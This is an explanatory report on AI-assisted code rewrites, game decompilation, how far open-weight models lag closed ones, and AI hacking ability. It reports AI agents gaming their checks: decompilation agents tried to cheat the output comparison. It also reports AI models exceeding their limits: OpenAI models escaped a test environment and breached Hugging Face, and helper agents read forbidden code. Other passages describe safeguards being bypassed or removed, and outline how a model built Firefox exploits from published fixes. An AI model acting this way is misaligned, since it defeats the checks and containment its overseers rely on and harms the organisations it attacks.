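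A clean room is useful evidence, but the law doesn't require one. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), Accolade wanted to sell games for Sega's Genesis console without a licence from Sega. Its engineers copied the machine code in Sega's game cartridges, converted it into readable form, and wrote a manual on how to make a compatible game. The appeals court ruled that the copying was fair use because Accolade had a legitimate reason to study the unprotected functional parts of the code and no other way to access them.

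In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the copied material remained in the finished product. Google had used about 11,500 lines of Java declarations in Android. Declarations name each function and specify how programmers call it. Google wrote its own code to carry out the functions. The Supreme Court ruled that the copying was fair use, without deciding whether copyright covered the declarations. Both cases concerned copying that let programmers make new products, so neither gives a company permission to copy a competitor's whole program.

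Other laws can still apply when copyright doesn't. A patent covers an invention even if someone else arrives at it independently, so a clean room is no defence. Trade-secret law generally lets people take apart a product they obtained lawfully, but not use a secret they know someone stole. A contract may forbid reverse engineering, and a customer who does it anyway can break the contract without infringing copyright.

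### Chardet and the five-day rewrite

Chardet is a program that detects a text's character encoding. Mark Pilgrim released it in 2006 under the LGPL, a licence that requires modified versions to keep the same terms. Dan Blanchard, who has maintained chardet since 2012, wanted to change the licence because it had kept the program out of Python's standard library. In February 2026 he used Claude to write a new version in five days. In *chardet rewrite controversy*, Blanchard estimates that doing it alone would have taken months at best. The new version was 41 times as fast as the old one.

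Blanchard wrote the requirements and Claude wrote the code, which resembles the two-team procedure. But Blanchard had worked on the original for more than a decade, and Claude had learned it in training and could describe much of its design from memory, with some mistakes.

Blanchard told Claude not to look at the old code and blocked its first attempts to do so. He later directed it to a few old files that were almost entirely his own work. Two days into the project, helper agents that Claude had started read a 567-line file from the old program without being told to. By then the main detection code was finished, and Claude was making the new version compatible with existing software. Blanchard calls the process an approximation of a clean room.

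According to *The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026), Pilgrim objected that Blanchard had no right to change the licence because he had seen so much of the original code. Blanchard answered that a clean room is only a way to produce independent code, and that anyone could check whether his code was independent. A plagiarism checker found an average similarity of 0.04 percent between the new version and the previous one.

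A low similarity score doesn't prove that the new program is independent of the old one. Corbet points out that a translation of chardet into Lisp, a very different programming language, would also look dissimilar, but most people would agree that it was derived from the original. Blanchard's evidence about the design is more persuasive. The old program ran many detectors in parallel and picked the result with the highest confidence, whereas the new one narrows down the possible encodings in 12 successive steps. The *Altai* test covers this kind of structure as well as the wording. But Blanchard is a party to the dispute and chose the comparisons himself, and no court has ruled on the rewrite.

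### The Claude Code leak

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. Much of it is a harness, the software that connects a model to a user's files and tools, assembles the model's prompts and carries out its actions. On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally included a debugging file in an update. The file pointed to an unprotected archive of about 512,000 lines of code in some 1,900 files, according to *Claude Code Source Leak*, a timeline by Kilo, a competing developer of coding tools. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release. *Anthropic Code Crisis Creates Copyright Contradiction* (Ball, 2026) notes that the archive did not include the weights of any Claude model.

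People copied the code to GitHub, the main site for sharing software, within hours. Anthropic sent a takedown notice, and GitHub disabled about 8,100 repositories (project folders), many of them legitimate copies of one that Anthropic had published itself. The next day Anthropic asked GitHub to restore all but one repository and 96 copies of it, according to AkitaOnRails' *Claude Code's Source Code Leaked. Here's What We Found Inside* (2026), a software developer's account.

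By then a Korean developer, Sigrid Jin, had published a rewrite called claw-code. He started at about 4 a.m. on the day of the leak and used agents built on OpenAI's Codex to port the main features from TypeScript to Python before sunrise. In *Rewriting Project Claw Code*, Jin (writing as instructkr, 2026) described the result as a clean-room rewrite.

Claw-code wasn't a clean-room reimplementation in the usual sense. Jin wrote in the same document that he had studied the leaked code, and that the overnight session began with reading the original's structure. His repository at first contained the leaked code itself. After removing it, he kept a tool for comparing the rewrite with a local copy of the original. The project had no second team that worked only from a specification. AkitaOnRails calls claw-code an "inspired reimplementation", which seems a fairer description.

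The first version was also far from complete. Its main source folder had only eight Python files, although Kilo describes it as a rewrite of the entire codebase. The commands that Jin documented mostly summarised the port, listed its parts or compared them with the original's, and he acknowledged that it was not yet a full replacement. He produced mainly an outline of Claude Code overnight, which is far less work than rebuilding its half a million lines.

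Claw-code has since become a usable program, written mostly in another language, Rust. Users have to supply an API key for a model from Anthropic, OpenAI or another company, according to UltraWorkers' *Claw Code*, the project's later documentation. Claw-code therefore replaces the harness but not Claude. It is unclear how closely it matches Claude Code in daily use.

The leak may have helped established competitors more than it helped Jin. The code contained 44 switches for features that Anthropic had built but not released, so a competitor could start work on similar features before Anthropic launched its own. It also showed how Claude Code decides what information to give the model at each step, which outsiders had worked out only in part. No competitor has said how much time this saved.

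### Does claw-code infringe copyright?

Anthropic's takedown notice targeted direct copies of the leaked code. *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that claw-code was still online a month after the leak. Anthropic does not appear to have sued over claw-code.

Changing a program's language or the order of its operations doesn't necessarily avoid infringement, because US law counts a translation as a derivative work and *Altai* allows for protection of a program's structure. Some commentators thought the change of language would be enough, and Ball goes further, writing that copyright stops applying if someone changes the order of operations. Copyright still doesn't cover the general idea of a coding agent or the steps any such agent needs, so a court would have to compare what claw-code took with what it could have built from those ideas alone.

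Jenkins doubts that the earlier fair-use cases would help claw-code much. Accolade copied Sega's code to make its own games, whereas claw-code does much the same job as Claude Code and could take customers from it. A court might also treat claw-code as an adaptation of the original instead of something new.

Anthropic's copyright claim to Claude Code may be weaker than that of a company whose employees wrote their code by hand. About 90 percent of Claude Code was reportedly written with Claude Code itself, and US copyright requires a human author. Anthropic could argue that its engineers directed the work, but the courts haven't decided how much direction is enough.

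Claw-code and chardet broke clean-room procedure in different ways. Jin and his agents worked directly from the leaked code, but Codex had probably not been trained on it, since that version had been public for only a few hours. Claude read little of the old chardet code during the rewrite but had learned it in training. A careful AI project could have one model write a specification and another write the program from it in a separate session. That would work better for private code than for popular open-source code, which was probably in the second model's training data.

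### Rebuilding games from their finished code

Most companies that sell software keep the source code private and distribute only machine code, the instructions that a processor runs. Decompilation turns machine code back into source code that people can read and change. Hobbyists have decompiled old video games for years. In matching decompilation, they write source code that compiles to exactly the same machine code as the original, so a computer can check every attempt.

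That check makes the job well suited to AI agents, which can keep trying until the result matches. Many games used to take years to decompile. In early 2026, models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 could help, but they were expensive, and people had to clean up much of the code they wrote. Newer models, especially OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, work faster and more cheaply and write more natural code, according to Tom's Hardware's *Game decompilation hub freezes leaderboard*.

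The article reports that decomp.dev, a site that tracked these projects, decided in October 2026 to close its public index and leaderboard to new entries. The site's creator, Luke Street, said that AI could speed up decompilation significantly with human guidance. He also complained that people were using AI to finish other teams' projects against their wishes and to rush out barely working versions of games. These complaints are good evidence that AI has made the work easier, but they don't measure the speed-up for complete, well-written projects.

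Some of the new versions are made by static recompilation, in which a tool automatically translates the original machine code into a form that runs on a modern PC. This skips decompilation, as GamesRadar's *The community aspect of decompilation has been broken* explains, and AI has made the process very easy. A quick release on a new machine therefore doesn't mean that anyone has recovered the game's source code.

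Maurice Heumann tried a more ambitious project, using 17 AI agents at once to decompile *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2*. He said that the game ran and that he had fixed most of the errors. Activision, the game's publisher, then had his video removed and blocked access to the site that hosted the code, according to Playground.ru's *Activision удалила материалы ИИ-декомпиляции Call of Duty*. Tom's Hardware reports that his agents tried to cheat the check that compared their output with the original, so even an automatic test needs some supervision.

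Matching decompilation is almost the opposite of a clean room, because the people doing it study the original throughout and try to reproduce its machine code exactly. In *Sega v. Accolade*, the court allowed copying a program to understand it, but Accolade's finished games contained very little of Sega's code. A hobbyist who publishes a complete decompiled game has a weaker argument than Accolade did. Activision's takedown doesn't settle the legal question, because no court examined the project.

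The Spanish studio Digital Sun postponed a public test of its game *ReVamp* because it feared someone would use AI to clone the game and sell the clone first, according to VGC's *ReVamp developer cancels public playtest in case AI users reverse engineer it* (2026). The studio was reacting to reports about other games, not to a clone of its own. Its worry makes sense because keeping source code secret gives less protection if AI can quickly rebuild a program from the version customers download.

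AI companies can slow this work by restricting their models. Since late October, developers have reported that Claude Code refuses to help recreate existing games, even when they say they have permission. According to Constantin (2026), in *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games*, Anthropic hadn't announced any such change by 1 November. The reported block was inconsistent, since Claude Code kept doing the work for one developer until they asked it whether the rule applied. Blocked developers can try another company's model or an open-weight one.

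### Which parts of an AI system programmers can rewrite

Programmers can rebuild a harness from a description because it carries out steps they can write down, such as reading a file, sending text to the model or running a command. The same is true of inference code. Georgi Gerganov's llama.cpp, for example, was new code for Meta's published LLaMA design. vLLM and SGLang are separate programs that can both run Kimi K3. Programmers can rewrite training code too, though they still need the data, the recipe and the computing power to use it.

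Programmers can't write a model's weights from a specification the way they can write code. The specification might require the model to translate French or solve equations, but a programmer can't work out from that the billions of numbers needed. Someone without the original weights has to retrain or distil a model, and AI agents that speed up the programming don't remove the cost of that training.

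### Does copyright cover weights?

The courts haven't settled whether copyright protects model weights. One argument against protection is that training software calculates the weights and no human writes them. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the US courts refused copyright for a work whose only listed author was an AI system, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. A second argument is that weights are purely functional, because developers choose them for how well the model performs and not for anything they express.

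Developers can reply that people choose the data, the architecture and the training settings. In 1884 the Supreme Court upheld copyright in a photograph of Oscar Wilde because the photographer had composed the scene, even though a machine had made the image. Ball notes that people now cite this case to claim copyright in works made with AI. The comparison is weaker for weights, because a photographer can roughly foresee the picture but no developer can foresee the value of a particular weight. *Allen v. Perlmutter* may clarify how much human control copyright requires, but it concerns a work made with hundreds of prompts, so it won't necessarily answer the question for weights.

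If copyright doesn't cover weights, a developer whose weights leak will have to rely mainly on trade-secret law and contracts. These are more useful against the person who leaked the files than against strangers who download them once they are public. Meta's takedown requests over LLaMA didn't settle whether copyright covers weights, because a website can remove files without a court ruling. This question matters much less to someone who retrains or distils a model, since neither method copies the original weights.

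## How long does keeping a model closed delay others?

People who want to run the equivalent of a closed model on their own hardware usually have to wait for another developer to train a comparable model and publish its weights. The catch-up lag is the time between a closed model's release and the release of the first open-weight model that performs as well on a stated measure. Most estimates for 2026 are between three and seven months, although estimates based on some tests are longer. A competitor may be slow because it lacks chips, or quick because it had the same idea, so the lag is not a direct measure of the delay that secrecy causes.

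### Lag in overall ability

In October 2025, Epoch AI measured how long open-weight models took to match closed ones on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Across the index levels that both had reached, the lag since January 2023 averaged 3.5 months, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag varied a lot. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, but in 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model for about seven weeks.

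For 2026, Epoch AI changed its method. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date when the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. This standard was generous, because an open-weight model counted as caught up if it scored higher in as few as 5 percent of random resamplings of the benchmark scores. When Epoch AI required a higher score outright, the average lag rose to six months. The increase from three months in the earlier estimate to four is weak evidence that the gap grew, because the method changed and four months is well within the earlier confidence interval.

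The newest figures come from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, so the lag on release day is lower than the average over time. If K3.1 Pro remains the best open-weight model for 100 days, the time between the release of K3's weights and K3.1 Pro's, its average lag will be 64 + 50 = 114 days.

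Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, divided the history of language models into three periods. They used different benchmarks for each, because old tests become too easy to tell new models apart. They then timed how long open-weight models took to match the first leading closed model of the period:

| Period | Closed model | First open-weight match | Time taken |
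|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1-405B, July 2024 | About 17 months from its API launch |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | Updated DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 | 8.5 months |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 months |

The time taken to match a closed model roughly halves with each period, but this pattern depends on the choice of closed models. Open-weight models took six months to pass OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests. In the first period, DeepSeek-V3 came within about a point of GPT-4o after seven months, less time than anyone took to match o1-preview. Three data points are too few to establish a trend, and Epoch AI's averages don't show one.

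The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts its overall ability close to that of GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025, six months earlier. Cloutier and colleagues found the same lag for this pair. CAISI used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates task difficulty and model ability together, so it can compare models that took different tests. On its scale, a gain of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise an even chance to ten in 11.

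Other estimates are less formal. In February 2026, Lambert expected open models to stay six to nine months behind closed ones (*Open models in perpetual catch-up*). After Kimi K3 launched in July, his newsletter, Interconnects, shortened this estimate to perhaps three to five months.

### Lag in hacking ability

Governments have paid particular attention to cyber ability, the skill of finding software flaws and breaking into computer systems. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published its first comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. It estimates that leading open-weight models lag the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025.

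UK AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that normally require ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The seven-month figure comes from simulated company networks. One has about 20 computers and requires a 32-step attack, which UK AISI thinks would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. UK AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. The networks also have no defenders trying to stop the attack. However, the testers made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so these models may be slightly more capable than the results suggest.

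The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro didn't get as far on the network. But on short tasks that V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both always solved, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

CAISI used different tests and also found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, measured the length of hacking tasks, in human working time, at which models failed half the time. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, that length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and open models were 5.7 months behind. Together, these figures imply that the best open models could handle tasks about half as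 long as the best closed models could.

Z.ai released a stronger model, GLM-5.3, in August 2026, and testers have reached quite different conclusions about it. Most of the results below come from The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The six-to-seven-month estimate comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which uses an index Epoch AI built from about 15 cyber benchmarks.

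| Tester | What it measured | Result for GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Working attacks on software flaws | Succeeded in 12 percent of attempts, compared with 14 percent for Anthropic's Mythos |
| CAISI's parent agency, NIST | Cyber ability | About 4 months behind |
| Epoch AI | Index of cyber benchmarks | 6 to 7 months behind |
| Irregular, a security firm | Long attack scenarios | Completed 3 of 13, compared with 9 of 10 for GPT-6 Astra on a similar test |

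### Why the estimates differ

The choice of benchmark can double the measured lag between the same two developers. Raschka found DeepSeek-R1 130 days behind when it was released in January 2025. OpenAI had released o1-preview 130 days earlier, on 12 September 2024. On Cloutier and colleagues' tests, R1 was still 12 points short, and DeepSeek didn't close the gap until it updated the model in May. The two sources also disagree about Kimi K3. It scored above Fable 5, which Anthropic had released in June, on Cloutier and colleagues' tests, but only matched a model from April on Raschka's index. SemiAnalysis still prefers Fable for its own daily work.

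Some of the disagreement arises because developers can tune a model to a public test by training it on very similar tasks. *How far behind are open models?* compares results from nine public benchmarks and eight private ones. Open models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 follow the same pattern:

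| Test | Can developers see it? | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | Yes | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Yes | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |

Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but on PortBench it scored well below the older Opus 4.6. Tuning may not fully explain this, because PortBench is also harder. When every model scores above 90 percent, as on GPQA, their scores can't differ much.

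Models can also remember material from their training. Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws in open-source code. In about 80 percent of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had used code it reconstructed from memory, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. Closed models may do this too. Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers probably tune more aggressively to public benchmarks, which would make its four-month estimate too low.

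Open-weight models also tend to do worse on long tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Kimi K3 on the same 32-step network. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven.

Small differences in reliability compound over a task like this. A model that gets each of 32 steps right 98 percent of the time will finish 52 percent of its attempts, while one that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will finish only 19 percent. This can't be taken as the full explanation, since UK AISI couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked a particular hacking skill or because it was bad at sustaining a long plan.

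All these estimates measure the lag from the date a closed model becomes public, but developers often have the model well before then. Cloutier and colleagues say that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They also suppose that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days before it released Fable. Counting from the end of training would add that time to the lag, minus however long the open-weight developer held back its own model. Z.ai, for example, delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks for safety testing. Outsiders rarely know when either developer finished training.

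### Why the lag is not the delay that secrecy causes

To measure how long secrecy delays others, researchers have to compare what happened with what would have happened if the developer had released more. The delay depends on what the developer withheld and from whom.

If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights in June 2026, anyone with enough hardware could have run the model within days. On Raschka's index, an open-weight model had passed Fable 5 by early November at the latest. For people who just want to run a model this capable, withholding the weights may have caused almost all of the delay, which was at most five months. This assumes Anthropic would still have trained Fable 5 if it had to give the weights away, which is doubtful.

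If Anthropic had published only its methods, a competitor that wanted to train its own model would still have needed chips, data and a training run of perhaps three months. The lag therefore overstates the time Anthropic gained by keeping its methods secret. It may also understate the time complete secrecy would gain, because competitors can learn from a closed developer's papers, its employees and the answers it sells.

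A shortage of computing power doesn't explain the lag very well. Lambert points out that many people expected the gap to widen because the top American companies have vastly more resources than open-weight developers, but it didn't. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations and OpenAI trained GPT-5 with 6.6 × 10²⁵, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on Epoch's index and GPT-5 scores 150, with overlapping error bars. By these estimates, Moonshot nearly matched GPT-5 in under six months with about an eleventh of the compute. Reaching a level that someone else has already reached seems to take much less compute, perhaps because methods have improved in the meantime or because the follower can distil the leader's outputs.

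Lambert thinks distillation probably explains much of the catching up. He expects it to matter less as developers use more reinforcement learning, which depends less on a teacher model. Laboratories also pick up ideas from one another. Lambert says that Chinese laboratories build openly on one another's work, and that employees in Silicon Valley discuss their companies' technical secrets with friends after work. Nobody has measured how much time these conversations save.

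Developers can also make the same advance independently. In April 2026, UK AISI recorded some of its largest ever jumps in cyber ability from two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Neither company publishes its full methods, so Anthropic's secrecy evidently did little to delay OpenAI. The two companies may have drawn on the same public research, or heard about each other's work.

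### What evidence could separate the causes?

The US tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies in autumn 2026, and in October Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that these changes could increase the lag to nine months. Raschka's December figure of 93 days shows no sign of this yet, but Moonshot may have finished most of its work on K3.1 Pro before either change took effect. If the lag does grow, the timing alone won't show which change was responsible. A more informative test would compare a developer that lost access to chips but had never relied on distillation with one that kept its chips but lost its teacher model.

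Differences between developers suggest that access to chips isn't enough to catch up quickly. US chip controls don't apply to Amazon, yet its Ergo was 175 days behind at release, compared with 64 for Moonshot's K3.1 Pro. But Amazon may not have tried as hard as Moonshot to build a leading open-weight model, and without knowing how much each company spent, we can't conclude much more from the comparison.

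Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so competitors had little chance to distil it. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 still came close to Mythos on Anthropic's own test of software attacks about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Z.ai's attempt to distil Fable had failed, so it apparently didn't need to learn these skills directly from Anthropic's strongest models, although it did use other closed models as teachers.

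Whether a developer publishes a method does not reliably predict how fast it spreads. DeepSeek worked out its own version of o1's unpublished approach in four months, while some competitors took almost two years to adopt the attention design DeepSeek had published. A fair comparison would need many published and secret methods that competitors wanted equally and could equally afford to try.

The best evidence of how long keeping a model closed delays others is in AI companies' internal records. These would show when a company first tried an idea, whether the idea came from a paper, a new employee or the company's own experiments, and how long the company waited for chips. Companies have little reason to publish these records, especially if the records would support an accusation of distillation.

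### Is a delay of a few months useful?

The best case for withholding a model is that defenders can use the time. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, explain that Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview so that trusted defenders could use it first. These defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before a comparable open-weight model arrived. UK AISI makes a similar argument, calling the lag "preparation time". Defenders can also regain their lead, because by the time an open-weight model matches one closed model, they may have access to a better one.

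Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic and are defending its decision. The count of vulnerabilities found also overstates how much safer the software became, because someone still has to write each fix and users have to install it. The head start came from restricting who could use the model at all. If Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone through an API while keeping the weights private, attackers could have tried to get past its safeguards from the first day.

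The argument that keeping a model closed does little to delay others starts from how short the lag is. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasts this with Moonshot's launch of Kimi K3 ten weeks later. But on a test of 41 software flaws, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best closed models did so for 20 on average, so it isn't a good counterexample. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is a better one, because Anthropic's own test suggests that Z.ai needed only about four months to catch up, although Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months would still fit Amodei's range.

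Secrecy is most useful when only one or two developers have a dangerous ability, few people can use their models, and defenders have work they can finish within months. Fixing flaws in a web browser is an example, because its maker can send the fix to most users automatically. The case for secrecy is much weaker for general coding ability, where Lambert expects open models to stay close behind because public code is plentiful and a program can check the answers. A few months' delay also does little for a hospital or power company that needs years to replace its old equipment, unless it can protect that equipment in the meantime.

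## Who gains when capabilities spread faster?

When a developer publishes a model's weights, businesses, researchers, security teams and criminals can all download them on the same day. An earlier release gives all of them access sooner. Price savings are the easiest benefit to measure. The harms are clearest in computer security, where researchers got an open-weight model to break into a current web browser for about $1,000.

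### Lower prices and less dependence on a few companies

Revolut, a European online bank, says its coding costs fell by 90 percent after it moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* The German software company SAP has also replaced some of the most expensive models in its products with open-weight ones. In a survey by the consultancy Capgemini, nearly six in ten senior executives at large companies planned to use more of these cheaper models over the next year.

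The 90 percent is Revolut's own figure, and it doesn't show whether the engineers got as much done with the cheaper models. The saving may come more from the developers' low prices than from competition between hosts, since most of Kimi K3's first hosts charged Moonshot's price. Over time, public weights should still limit what any host can charge, since customers can switch hosts or rent chips themselves.

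In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging US policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They argued that competition from open models stops the gains from AI being concentrated in "a few hands". Many of the signatories would profit from wider use of open models, but relying on one supplier is a real risk. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) notes that in June the US government used export controls to block the distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports that someone had bypassed Fable's cyber safeguards. Businesses that had built products on Fable had to wait or switch models, while those running downloaded weights could carry on.

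A business that uses open-weight models still depends on developers to publish better ones, and most of the best come from a few Chinese developers. People who want to run a model at home for privacy wait longer for frontier-level capabilities than companies with servers. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year, compared with a few months for open-weight models of any size.

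### Research that needs the weights

Interpretability researchers study how a network computes its answers. They read the hidden state at different layers, change it and see what happens to the output. Commercial APIs generally don't allow this, and even Carlini and colleagues' method could recover only a closed model's last layer.

Researchers also need weights to retrain a model in ways its developer wouldn't offer as a service. *Spurious Rewards* cast doubt on several cheap replications of DeepSeek-R1 with an experiment that required retraining models from several companies.

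Independent testers benefit because downloaded weights stay the same. A hosted model can change during a study, as Kimi K3 apparently did when it stopped calling itself Claude. Testers with the weights can also remove a model's refusals and measure what it can do without them. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that Anthropic did this with GLM-5.3 and found that the altered model could still perform most of its normal tasks.

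It is hard to say how much safer any of this research has made AI systems. A developer can also let outsiders study a model in depth without publishing its weights, but then the developer chooses who checks it.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's internal systems and gained access to some datasets and credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the security team reconstructed the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. The team first sent the log to closed models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The team then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the attackers' data and the credentials in the log inside the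 company during that analysis.

The attackers turned out to be OpenAI's own closed models. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a second model with their safeguards switched off. *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the models escaped from the test environment and searched for the answers on Hugging Face. An open-weight model helped Hugging Face investigate the breach.

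Hugging Face benefited from the speed of open-weight progress. Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 about a month before the attack. The security firm Graphistry said GLM-5.2 was the first open-weight model it had tested that it would recommend for "frontier-like" cybersecurity work, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). If the agents had attacked in May, Hugging Face might have had to use a weaker model or do more of the analysis by hand.

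Drawing on the incident, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that attackers already use agents without guardrails, and that open source is the fastest way to give every defender the same capabilities. He has also said that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, calls that overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. He thinks the industry shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities, because attackers such as ransomware groups can change their tactics in a week, faster than defenders such as hospitals can adapt.

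The incident better supports a narrower claim, that security teams need a capable model that will examine attack code and can run on their own machines. An open-weight model meets both needs. Closed developers could meet the first by relaxing their safeguards for vetted defenders. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both have programmes for this. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in the same article, has had the same problem as Hugging Face, and still uses the older Claude Opus 4.6 because newer models' safeguards increasingly block legitimate analysis.

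Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It credited GLM-5.2 with reconstructing the attack, not with stopping it. Delangue has a commercial interest in the wider argument because his company's business depends on open models.

### How GLM-5.3 broke into Firefox

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes security fixes in its source code before it ships them to users. During the time between the two, called the patch gap, an attacker can study a fix to find the flaw and attack people who still have the old version, something that used to take scarce expertise.

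In October 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reported an Epoch AI experiment that tested whether GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into exploits by itself. The researchers gave the model a version of Firefox, a few simple tools and the public information available when that version came out. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), they told it to look for fixes that hadn't reached users yet, then gave it no more help. The goal was to build a web page that would steal a file from the computer of anyone who opened it.

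GLM-5.3 broke into all six versions of Firefox that were current between 17 September and 26 October, at a cost of about $1,000 each. It needed 12 to 48 hours per version, according to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), a report in Russian. Firefox has about 200 million users, so a criminal could recover the $1,000 spent on a version from a very small share of them.

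Besides the published fixes, the model needed an unpublished flaw to escape the isolated compartment in which Firefox runs web pages. It rediscovered the same flaw each time, so the six successes are less independent than they look. Mozilla closed the flaw in Firefox 159 on 27 October, so the same approach might do worse now. Still, finding an unknown flaw is more impressive than reading a fix. A similar attempt on Google's Chrome failed after the researchers had spent about $100,000.

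A closed model had shown much of this ability earlier. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview built working attacks from eight of 18 recent Firefox fixes, and that its publicly available models could also build some with their safeguards off. Anthropic's result isn't directly comparable with Epoch AI's, because Epoch AI required a complete attack on each version and Anthropic counted individual fixes. With GLM-5.3, anyone with enough hardware could use the ability unmonitored.

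Attacking people who put off updates has become cheaper. In an Anthropic test described by Kumari, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two known Chrome flaws into a working attack for $20.40, with 20 minutes of human attention. The task was much easier than Epoch AI's Chrome task because the researchers told the model which flaws to use.

Mozilla plans to stagger some of its fixes so that an attacker is less likely to see clues to two layers of defence at once, according to Thomas in *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps*. It already keeps some of the tests that accompany fixes private until users have the update. Although Firefox is open source, Mozilla protects its users partly by controlling when it discloses information.

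### Do defenders gain more in the long run?

Mozilla reports in *The zero-days are numbered* that an early version of Mythos Preview found 271 vulnerabilities, which Mozilla fixed in a single Firefox release. It argues that attackers have had an advantage because some flaws could be found only through costly human work, and an attacker can spend months looking for just one. If models make every flaw cheap to find, Mozilla argues, defenders can fix them all and that advantage shrinks.

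This argument is strongest for old code, which contains a limited number of flaws. But GLM-5.3 found a serious flaw in versions of Firefox released after the clean-up, even though Mozilla had early access to one of the strongest closed models. New code also brings new flaws, so defenders have to keep searching.

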